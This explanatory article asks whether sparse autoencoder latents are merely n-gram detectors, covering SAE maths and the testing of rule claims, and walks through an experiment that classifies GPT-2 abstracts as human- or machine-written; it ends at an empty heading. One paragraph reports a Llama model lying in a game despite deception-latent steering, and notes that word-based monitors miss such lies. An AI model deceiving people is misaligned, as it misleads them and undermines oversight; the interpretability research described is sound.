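# Do sparse autoencoder features reduce to n-gram detectors?

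## Sparse autoencoders, n-grams and word counts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, and they mean very little to a person reading them directly. The SAE rewrites each list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is called a latent (many papers write "feature"), and a latent fires when its value is above zero. Many latents look meaningful to a person who reads the texts on which they fire. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

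This latent seems to detect more than the words "Golden Gate", since it also fires on relevant images, although the sample texts printed for it all contain those words. If it responded only to that word pair, a few lines of code that count word pairs could replace it. For most latents, finding out whether such code would be enough takes a proper test, which requires understanding how a language model stores text and how to turn text into counts.

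### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, merges them into one new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Words and Tokens*). Most English words become one token, usually with the preceding space attached, and rare words become several.

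Tokens do not always match whole words. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence, but the capitalized "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". A latent may therefore fire on one form of a word but not the other.

Inside a transformer, the standard design for large language models, each token starts as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small, a model that SAE researchers often use). The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream is this running sum, one for each token position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, stress that only one kind of component, attention, moves information from one position to another. In its simplest form, attention at position $i$ computes a weighted sum of the vectors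 $x_j$ at that position and the earlier ones:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one, and they are larger where the vector at position $j$ resembles the vector at position $i$. The sum stops at $i$ because the model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn nothing if that token were already among its inputs. Designers therefore set the similarity score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero.

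The vector at a position depends only on the token there and the earlier tokens in the model's input window. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" can carry information about the chicken and the road, but none about "tired". Similarly, a latent for the phrase "delve into" cannot detect the complete phrase until the token "into", because at "delve" the model can at most predict what follows. The word "delve" also generally produces different vectors in different contexts, so a latent could do much more than detect a word, but whether it does is an empirical question.

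A finding about one layer's latents also need not hold for another layer's. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the residual stream mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token in the highest layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore chose a layer three quarters of the way up GPT-2 small, late enough to hold many features but before the layers that specialise in the next token. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model.

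### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one residual-stream vector $x$ at a time and has two parts. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually far larger than $d$. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the code. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the basic version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

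$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of weights, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant offsets. All four are learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it fires on a given $x$, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the space of activations. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus $b_{\text{pre}}$.

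Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes firing. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty has a side effect: it charges for the size of a latent's value as well as for the fact that it fires, and so it pushes all positive values towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero:

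$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. If the values before this last step are 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.2, ReLU gives 2.1, 0, 0.3 and 1.2, while TopK with $k = 2$ gives 2.1, 0, 0 and 1.2. The third latent fires under ReLU but not under TopK, so where a latent fires depends partly on which design is used.

Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. Some of what the model computes is therefore missing from the latents.

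### How people read a latent

Neither loss contains a term for meaning. Training rewards good reconstruction from few latents, so people have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. They usually run the SAE over a large collection of text, sort the passages by how strongly the latent fires, and read the top of the list. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers often use a language model to read the passages. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method, in which a language model is given some texts where the latent's value is high and some where it is low, and is asked which concept the high group shares. A language model can then mark new texts for that concept, and the agreement between its marks and the latent's values serves as a score.

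The resulting labels vary widely. Those that Peng and colleagues collect from earlier work include "Something that ends in 'it'" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn", which a text search could nearly reproduce. Another label is for criticism of inaction by Congress, and its sample texts share no single telling phrase.

Reading only the top of the list also misses most of a latent's behaviour. Weak firings tend to be less specific. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent appears to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. And the list omits all passages on which the latent does not fire.

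### From two sentences to a count table

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive units. With words as the units, "delve" is a unigram, "delve into" a bigram and "delve into the" a trigram. The simplest language models estimate the probability of a word from counts of how often it followed the $n-1$ words before it. N-grams can be compared with latents using a table of counts, with one row per text and one column per n-gram. The list of columns is the count vocabulary.

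Take text A, "The authors delve into the data.", and text B, "Delve deeper, then delve again." With single words as units, all letters in lower case and punctuation dropped, the table has eight columns:

| Text | the | authors | delve | into | data | deeper | then | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table does not record word order, and its columns depend on choices the analyst made beforehand. If capitalization counts, "The" and "the" get separate columns, and so do "Delve" and "delve". Text B then has one of each instead of two of the same, and the table grows to ten columns. If punctuation marks count as units, the comma and the full stop also get their own columns. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about a picnic that has 16 words without punctuation and 18 with it, and they say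 both choices depend on the task. Large language models generally receive punctuation as separate tokens, so a table without it lacks columns for some tokens on which a latent may fire.

The two texts no longer overlap when the analyst counts word bigrams. Text A gives "the authors", "authors delve", "delve into", "into the" and "the data", while text B gives "delve deeper", "deeper then", "then delve" and "delve again". The bigram "deeper then" exists only because the analyst removed the comma.

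Character n-grams ignore word boundaries unless the analyst keeps the spaces. The word "delve" contains the character trigrams "del", "elv" and "lve". A column for "elv" counts "delve", "delves" and "delving" together, which is useful for a latent that fires on all forms of the verb, but it also counts "twelve" and "shelves". A latent may therefore closely match a column in one table and no column in another, even when both tables are built from the same texts.

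Word-count tables from real text have many columns. The number of distinct words grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length, so a collection four times as long needs somewhat more than twice as many columns. Counting bigrams or characters adds more columns.

### Putting the two side by side

A latent has a value at every token, but a row of the table describes a whole text, so pooling is used to reduce the latent's values over a text to one number. If the values over six tokens are 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 3. If the latent fires twice, as in 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0, the mean doubles to 1 and the maximum stays at 3. Mean pooling therefore suits a comparison with counts, at least among texts of equal length, while maximum pooling keeps only the strongest firing.

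With one pooled value $u_t$ and one count $v_t$ for each text $t$, the Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})(v_t - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})^2 \, \sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all texts. $r$ lies between −1 and 1 and does not change if all the latent's values are multiplied by a positive constant. Suppose that four texts contain "delve" 0, 0, 1 and 3 times, and that the latent's mean values there are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Then $r$ is about 0.87, a high correlation, even though the latent fired in the second text, where the word never occurs. If a latent never fires in the sample, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so $r$ is undefined. Such dead latents are common. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 percent of the latents did not fire once in ten million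 tokens.

An n-gram rule is a list of n-grams, possibly with wildcards that match any token. It predicts that the latent fires exactly where one of them occurs, which is more specific than predicting totals. Precision is the share of the rule's matches at which the latent fires, and recall is the share of the latent's firings that the rule matches. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still received a high score. In a hypothetical example, "stop" occurs 100 times, and the latent fires on 20 of those occurrences and nowhere else. The rule "stop" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. If "don't stop" accounts for 12 of the 20 firings and the latent fires every time it occurs, the rule "don't stop" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6.

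Precision and recall are easy to confuse across papers, because some authors grade the latent as a detector of a concept, while Gao and colleagues grade the explanation as a predictor of the latent. Templeton and colleagues check "specificity", whether the concept is present when the latent fires, which corresponds to a rule's recall. They had more trouble measuring "sensitivity", how reliably the latent fires on text that fits the description, which corresponds to the rule's precision. Gao and colleagues likewise found that precision took a lot of computation to measure when a large language model has to simulate the latent from its explanation. A list of top passages can't show precision either, because even if it shows that a latent's strongest firings fall on "stop", it leaves out the 80 occurrences of "stop" on which the latent didn't fire.

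An informal 2024 experiment on detecting machine-written text used the word "delve" to illustrate the sceptic's suspicion. Suppose the top 20 passages for a latent all contain "delve". If the latent is a plain counter, it fires equally strongly on every "delve" and on nothing else, and a single column in a table of word counts could replace it. But it might instead fire on "delve" in academic prose and stay at zero when the sentence is about digging, or it might also fire a little less strongly on "explore" and "examine". The top 20 passages could look the same in each case, so they may not show whether the latent is more than a counter of "delve".

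## What the hypothesis claims and what would follow from it

The suspicion about "delve" applies to any latent. *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, the informal post that the example comes from, raises it for the latents that best separate human abstracts from machine-written ones. Each might simply detect an n-gram that is more common in one kind of text. According to the post, if this were true "in the strongest form", SAEs would be useless for text analysis, because counting n-grams is much easier.

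Someone who calls latents n-gram detectors may mean any of four things:

- The correlation claim: many latents correlate with some n-gram.
- The rule claim: most latents fire if and only if one of a short list of n-grams is present.
- The replacement claim: n-gram counts do as well as latents on any text-analysis task.
- The statistics claim: latents reflect the statistics of the training text and not the model's computation.

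Under the strong version of the hypothesis, counts can replace every latent without loss. This version combines the replacement claim with a rule claim that covers every latent instead of most of them.

Saying that a latent correlates with a word is a much weaker claim than saying that it follows a rule. In the made-up sample of four texts above, the correlation was 0.87 even though the latent fired in a text without the word. The claim that latents follow rules also allows for exceptions, and a task may depend on exactly those exceptions. If word counts and latents do equally well on a task, that doesn't show how the latents work. For example, word counts should separate chemistry abstracts from law abstracts almost perfectly, whatever the latents respond to.

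### Word detectors and the model's computation

The statistics claim is the most damaging of the four for interpretability, and people tend to infer it from the others. A very small model shows why the inference fails. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer with no layers at all. It looks up a vector for the current token in a table $W_E$ and multiplies that vector by a second table $W_U$, which gives a score for every possible next token:

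$$T = W_U W_E$$

Without attention, the model has to predict the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is approximate bigram log probabilities. For example, "Obama" should get a high score after "Barack".

Now suppose that someone trains an SAE on this model's vectors. Every "delve" has the same vector, so each latent has one fixed value $f(w)$ for each token $w$. If text $t$ has $L_t$ tokens and contains $w$ exactly $c_t(w)$ times, the latent's mean over the text is

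$$u_t = \frac{1}{L_t} \sum_w c_t(w)\, f(w)$$

This is a weighted sum of unigram counts. Any classifier that uses the mean latent values could therefore use the counts instead, so the replacement claim holds exactly. If each latent fires on only a few tokens, the rule claim holds too, and high correlations will be common. But the statistics claim is false, because the model predicts from the vector alone, and the latents are the parts of that vector. Without the part for "Barack", the model would have no basis for predicting "Obama". The latents do reflect the statistics of the training text, but the model's computation consists entirely of those statistics.

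Word detectors can also appear where the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the results. In many settings, automatic explanations of these latents scored about as well as explanations of latents from the trained models. The latents from the randomized models also tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. Their firing patterns come from the text and the network's architecture, not from learned computation, though Heap and colleagues note that even a random network computes something, if only by preserving the sparse structure of its input. A list of the places where a perfect "delve" detector fires is therefore not enough to tell whether it came from a model that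 uses it or from one that has learned nothing.

The statistics claim needs its own evidence, and Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) offer some in *Tokenized SAEs*. They start from the finding that many latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small match common unigrams and bigrams. They hypothesize that these latents reflect token statistics more than interesting behaviour inside the model. To connect the two, they add the premise that short, common n-grams are so frequent in an SAE's training data that memorizing them is an easy way to lower the reconstruction error. Even if this is right, it explains only why an SAE devotes so many latents to words, not whether the model uses the directions of those latents.

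### Why the claim needs limits

Suppose that someone finds a latent that fires on criticism of Congress and offers it as a counterexample to the rule claim. A determined sceptic can always reply that the list of n-grams was too short. The value of any latent at position $i$ depends only on the tokens up to $i$:

$$z_i = f(t_0, t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

Here $t_0$ is the marker that opens every text. Dooms and Wilhelm note that if the vocabulary has $|T|$ tokens, there are at most $|T|^i$ different inputs at position $i$. In principle, one could write out every possible input, run the model on each, and keep those on which the latent fires. The result would be a list of n-grams with a precision and a recall of 1. Each entry must include the opening marker, because otherwise the entry for the one-word text "delve" would match every "delve" in every longer text.

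*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and reads at most three at a time. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs, so a latent in that model can only fire on some of those 14. The same reasoning holds for large models. The paper proves that any model that predicts one token at a time, with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. The state here is the whole text in the window, and the number of states grows as $T^K$. For GPT-3, the paper estimates about $10^{9632}$ possible steps between states, while the model was trained on about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.

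If $n$ and the list of n-grams are unlimited, every latent is an n-gram detector, even one that responds to sarcasm. The claim is then empty, because no observation could contradict it. Similarly, an analyst who lists the full context of every firing in a real sample gets a perfect score on that sample but can't predict firings in new text. A rule therefore has to be tested on text that nobody used to write it.

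To be testable, the hypothesis must limit both $n$ and the length of the list. A latent that depends on the previous 200 tokens is not an n-gram detector in any useful sense. The list needs a limit because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ trigrams, and many of those in a given sample occur only once, so a long enough list of trigrams can memorize the sample almost as well as a list of full contexts.

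Wildcards also need a limit, because they can make a rule too broad or add a concept to it without stating it. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an early forum post, describes a latent for "Let" followed by a variable name, as in "Let w" or "Let x". The rule "Let" plus any token also matches "Let me". A rule with a slot for single letters avoids this, but somebody first had to recognize that the latent is about letters. A list of 26 bigrams would probably work as well without such a slot.

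Ordinary wildcards can't express some patterns. Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small for a token that breaks a repetition, as when "A B C D" is followed by "A B" and then something other than C. A wildcard can't require that two positions hold the same token, or different ones. Another latent fires on text within quotation marks, especially within two nested pairs, and the opening marks may be any distance back. Gao and colleagues present these descriptions as subjective impressions, so the latents are possible rather than proven counterexamples to the strong version.

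The claim must also name the model, the layer and the SAE, because a statement about "most latents" could be true of one collection of SAEs and false of another. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* searches 3.5 million latents from five models for those that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. At layer 0, these latents were about 46 times as common in one public collection of SAEs as in another of comparable scale. The two collections differ in SAE design, but also in language model (Gemma and Llama), so the design may not explain the whole gap.

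A fully specified rule claim might be that, for at least 80 percent of the latents that fire at all in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, some rule of at most ten n-grams, each with at most three tokens and at most one wildcard, reaches a precision and a recall of 0.9 on new text. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can check the claim and might find it false.

### A latent for years

If the tokenizer gives each year its own token, a latent that fires on every year from 1800 to 1999 can be described as detecting either one concept or 200 unigrams. The same latent counts against the rule claim under a cap of ten n-grams and in favour of it under a cap of 500.

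The correlation claim gives a third result. Suppose the 200 years are equally common and occur independently in texts of equal length, and the latent has the same value at each. Its mean then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{200}$, about 0.07, with the count of any single year. Someone who looked only at its maximum correlation with word counts would conclude that the latent has nothing to do with words, even though it follows a simple list without error. If the table also counts pairs of characters, the column for "19" covers half of the years, and the correlation rises to about 0.7 as long as "19" rarely occurs elsewhere.

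Heap and colleagues use a measure better suited to such lists. They add up a latent's activation on each distinct token in its top examples and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is 0 if a single token accounts for all the activation and about 7.6 bits if 200 tokens share it equally. It reflects the length of the list but not whether the tokens are related, so a list of 200 different years would get the same value as a list of 200 unrelated words.

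We can learn more by changing the text. If the latent fires on "1987" in "1987 kilograms", it responds to the token even when the token doesn't mean a year. If it doesn't fire there, the context matters, and the list of unigrams has a precision below 1. If it also fires on "the year after the war", the list has a recall below 1. A latent that fires on all 200 tokens, in every context and nowhere else, is a word detector as far as its firing goes, and a text search for four-digit numbers that begin with 18 or 19 could replace it. But the list doesn't explain why one latent covers exactly the years.

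The answer may depend partly on the size of the SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. They also find that in larger SAEs each latent responds strongly to fewer unigrams. A latent for years in a medium-sized SAE might therefore split into latents for single years in a larger one, even though the language model is the same.

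### What would follow if the strong version were true

If n-grams worked as well as latents for text analysis, there would be no reason to use latents. Counting n-grams takes one pass over the text, and anyone can check the result by hand, whereas computing latents requires running a language model and then an SAE on every token.

To do equally well, counts would have to match latents at two tasks that Peng and colleagues distinguish. One is acting on a concept the analyst already has in mind, such as finding texts about dogs. The other is discovering a concept nobody specified, such as whatever makes people click on a headline. In one of their examples, a latent for protest fires on a headline that contains the word "protest" and on another about why people in Mexico are taking to the streets. An analyst who ranks word counts might find "protest" and "streets" listed separately and would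 have to notice that they belong together. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, counts would lose nothing here, because the latent would itself be only a list of such words.

For interpretability, the strong version would mean that a latent's label describes only the words it responds to. A latent labelled "deception" would respond to words such as "fraud" and "trick", so a monitor that relied on it would flag a news report about a swindler but miss a lie that contained no such words. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that turning such latents up or down did not stop a Llama model from lying in a game, which may mean that the labels were wrong or that the SAE had missed the mechanism behind the lies.

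"Reasoning" labels have the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use the example of backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another. A sentence about finding a route blocked and going back to try another expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it does not fire just because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it keeps firing when the reasoning is reworded. A latent that only detects "wait" might meet the first condition on ordinary data but would fail the other two. Ma and colleagues add that such words often occur alongside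 reasoning, so a latent for the word can still be informative about the text, even if the "reasoning" label is too strong.

Word detectors could still be useful to the model if the hypothesis were true. The product $W_U W_E$ from the transformer without layers also appears in the equations of every larger transformer, as the direct path from a token's vector to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues write that in larger models it often seems to represent pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which general grammatical rules don't cover. More complex latents also depend on word detection. To respond to "don't stop" but not to "stop", a model has to detect "stop" at the current position and bring in information about "don't" from an earlier one.

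Early layers have little information beyond the words themselves, and in the study of 3.5 million latents, single-token latents are concentrated in layer 0. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Latents that fire very often are mostly structural in early layers, semantic in middle layers, and tied to the model's output in the final layers. We should therefore expect a high share of word detectors in an early layer of a working model.

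### What would refute each claim

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Test that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Few latents have a higher maximum correlation than chance would give | Correlating latents with all n-gram counts, then repeating this with the texts shuffled |
| Rule | For most latents, even the best rule within the caps has low precision or recall on new text | Comparing the rule with the latent at each token; inserting or removing the listed n-grams |
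| Replacement | On at least one task, latents reliably beat counts | Training comparable classifiers on both and scoring them on new texts |
| Statistics | Latents contribute to the model's predictions in ways that random baselines don't reproduce | Changing latents inside the running model; repeating the analysis with randomized models and SAEs |

The replacement claim is the easiest to refute because it covers any task, so one task on which n-gram detectors do clearly worse than SAE features is enough. For the same reason, equal performance on the tasks tested can't establish the claim, however many there are.

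The rule claim is harder to refute, because an analyst who finds no good rule may not have searched well enough. Reading examples gives only a rough idea. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from a standard SAE on the model Qwen3.5-9B. For each latent, they checked whether at least six of ten contexts where it fired strongly shared a stable concept that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could not adequately capture. Only 17.2 percent passed, but the rest are not all word detectors, since a latent also fails if its contexts have nothing in common. Like a list of top passages, the test covers only strong firings.

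The usual quality scores cannot settle the statistics claim. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights kept at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. So even a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has found parts the model uses, unless the edit works better than the same edit with a partly random SAE. An edit that did work better would refute the statistics claim for the latent involved, whether that latent fires only on "delve" or fires on sarcasm.

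## The correlation test as it was first run

A simple way to look for word detectors is to count the n-grams in a set of texts and correlate the counts with every latent. Aaron Scher did this in 2024 in *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, the informal post with the "delve" example. Scher used GPT-2 small, which was already a small and old language model. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the post as preliminary and limited in scale and depth. Chatbots wrote most of the code, and Scher expects it contains some bugs, though probably none that would change the results drastically.

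The experiment is cheap to repeat. According to Scher, all of it runs in about 30 minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor.

### The texts

The abstracts come from *CHEAT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset with 15,395 human-written computer-science abstracts from IEEE Xplore, a database of scholarly papers. It also includes abstracts by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which was given papers' titles and keywords and asked for 200 words. Scher used only the human abstracts and the fully generated ones, not the two harder parts of the dataset, which contain human abstracts polished by ChatGPT and mixtures of polished and original sentences.

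Both classes are scientific abstracts on similar topics, which rules out some trivial clues, such as people's mentions of personal experience. The task is still fairly easy, because one model wrote all the machine texts from nearly the same prompt. Yu and colleagues trained several language models as detectors, and each reached an AUC of 100 percent on the generated abstracts. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Scher did not run such detectors but expects the best of them to beat SAEs.

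He took 5,000 texts, balanced between the two classes. He used 2,250 to fit the classifiers and 750 to compare variants during development, and he set aside the other 2,000 until the end.

The test uses only the first 49 tokens of each text, about the length of the shortest one. The abstracts in the dataset average 164 words, so the test covers roughly the opening quarter of a typical abstract and mostly misses phrases that tend to come near the end. But cutting the texts to equal length removes length as a clue, which matters because the prompt asked for 200 words, while people write abstracts of very different lengths. Since every mean is a sum divided by 49, the mean and the sum of a latent also have exactly the same correlations with any count. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who worked with a larger model, summed each latent over whole texts of varying length. Two of the latents that helped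 them recognize particular families of models were very sensitive to sentence length.

### The latents

The SAE is one of twelve that Bloom (2024) trained on 300 million tokens of web text in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists the release under February 2024. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream. Scher used only the SAE for the residual stream just before layer 8, after eight of the model's twelve layers, because the raw activations there had classified the development texts well and storing the latents of all layers would have taken too much memory.

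In this layer, the reconstruction accounts for 92.6 percent of the variance, and about 65 latents fire per token. An average latent therefore fires on about one token in 375. The 2,250 texts used for fitting contain 110,250 tokens, so an average latent would fire about 290 times in them if latents fired as often on abstracts as on web text.

Most latents fire less often than this average. Bloom says that in a good SAE, most latents fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in 10,000, or even one in 100,000. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 11 times in Scher's sample, so its correlations would depend on a few texts. Bloom found no dead latents in this layer on web text, but some latents may never fire on the openings of computer-science abstracts.

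Scher ran GPT-2 with TransformerLens, a software library that slightly changes the model's weights when it loads them. Bloom trained the SAEs on that version of the model, so anyone who repeats the test with GPT-2 from another library may get different values from the same SAE.

### Building the count vocabulary

A latent can only correlate with n-grams that have a column in the table. Scher counted n-grams with *CountVectorizer*, from the Python library scikit-learn. By default, it counts single words, converts capitals to lower case, ignores punctuation and drops one-letter words such as "a". These defaults would have hidden a common n-gram in the machine-written abstracts, ". The", where a new sentence begins with "The", because they count it as "the".

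The text "We built a tool. The tool works." shows how the settings differ:

| What the tool counts | Column that covers the start of the second sentence | Weakness of this column |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (default) | "the" | Also counts every other "the" |
| Word pairs | "tool the" | Misses sentences that follow any word except "tool" |
| Five characters within word boundaries, capitals kept | " The " | Also counts a capitalized "The" within a sentence |
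| Five characters anywhere, capitals kept | ". The" | Also counts words such as "Then" and "These" |

Scher merged the columns from a few settings and got 104,830 n-grams, compared with 5,570 in a simple version of the table. The post does not list the settings, but it mentions the n-gram " paper ", with a space at each end, which suggests that at least one setting counted runs of seven characters. Many of the columns overlap, so the table contains far fewer separate patterns than columns. For example, "this", " paper " and "this paper" all count the same words whenever an author writes "this paper".

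Anyone who repeats the test must decide how to handle rare n-grams. If an n-gram occurs in only one text, and a latent fires only in that text, their correlation is exactly 1. CountVectorizer keeps such n-grams by default, but its "min_df" setting removes those that occur in fewer than a chosen number of texts. A minimum of five or ten seems sensible for a sample of this size. The vocabulary should come from the texts used for fitting, and the held-out texts should use the same columns.

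CountVectorizer can count the language model's own tokens if an analyst replaces its default word splitter with the model's tokenizer. If the analyst also turns off lowercasing, each unigram column corresponds to a single token in the model's vocabulary, and punctuation marks are counted too. These tokens would probably be the best basic vocabulary for testing latents, with word and character n-grams added.

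Before adding punctuation columns, the analyst should look at the raw texts. In the dataset that Kuznetsov and colleagues used, human texts often had a space before the comma, probably because of how the data was prepared. A column for that pattern could separate the classes well without being evidence of how people write.

Scher's two tables also don't cover exactly the same text. He cut each abstract after 49 tokens for the latents, but at the average character length of 49 tokens for the n-gram counts. The counts therefore miss a few words that the latents cover when an abstract has many long words, and include a few that the model never processed when it has many short ones. Even a perfect detector for "delve" would then have a correlation slightly below 1 with the count of "delve". It would be better to cut by tokens, convert the remaining tokens back into text and count n-grams in that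 text.

### Classifying with latents and with counts

Before he looked at single latents, Scher compared the tables as wholes. He used logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is machine-written. He also tried more flexible classifiers, such as random forests, but none was consistently better. The tables gave these results:

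| Input to the classifier | Columns | Accuracy on 2,000 held-out texts | AUC on the same texts | Accuracy on 750 development texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 24,576 | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| Raw activations of GPT-2 | 768 | 0.924 | 0.978 | 0.919 |
| Activations rebuilt by the SAE | 768 | 0.918 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| N-gram counts, full | 104,830 | 0.909 | 0.973 | 0.885 |
| N-gram counts, simple | 5,570 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.897 |
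| N-gram counts, weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) | 5,570 | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.881 |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 1,536 | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.833 |
| Linguistic measures, such as readability | 12 | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.645 |

The latents beat the full n-gram counts by 3.5 percentage points. On 2,000 texts, this means about 1,888 correct answers against 1,818, or 112 errors against 182. Both classifiers were tested on the same texts, so checking whether the difference is larger than sampling error requires only the texts that exactly one of them got right. Let $b$ be the number of texts that only the latents got right, and $c$ the number that only the counts got right, so that $b - c$ is 70. If the two methods were equally good, each of these texts would be equally likely to fall in either group, and $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b + c}$.

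The post does not give $b$ and $c$ separately, but their sum can't exceed the total number of errors, $112 + 182 = 294$. It reaches that number only if no text defeated both classifiers. Therefore

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} \ge \frac{70}{\sqrt{294}} \approx 4.1$$

If the methods were equally good, a difference of at least 4.1 standard deviations would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The real number of standard deviations is probably higher, because some texts are likely to be hard for both classifiers. The 3.5-point difference is therefore very unlikely to come from the choice of test texts. The same calculation gives at least 2.5 standard deviations for the latents against the raw activations. The extra 99,260 columns in the full counts made no clear difference. The full and simple counts differ by only about ten texts, and the simple counts did better on the development texts.

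This result is the study's best evidence against the replacement claim, but $z$ accounts only for chance in which texts ended up in the test set. Different training texts or another way of counting could also change the gap. A classifier on counts has to learn a separate weight for each word, and many words appear only a few times in the 2,250 training texts. A latent that responds to several related words pools their evidence. The counts might therefore catch up with more training data, so their worse performance here doesn't show that the words themselves lack the information.

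The latents also beat the raw activations, even though the SAE computes the latents from those activations. The reason is probably the order of the steps. The encoder sets most latents to zero at each token, and only then does the analyst take the mean. Averaging the raw activations mixes all 49 tokens first, which can hide a pattern that occurs at one of them. The reconstruction points the same way, because its mean is a linear function of the mean latents:

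$$\bar{\hat{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \bar{z} + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Logistic regression on the mean reconstruction therefore can't use any information missing from the mean latents, and it reached only 0.918. Word counts share this advantage of the latents, because each word is detected at its position before the counts are summed. So the latents' lead over raw activations isn't evidence that they respond to more than words.

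### 2.6 billion correlations

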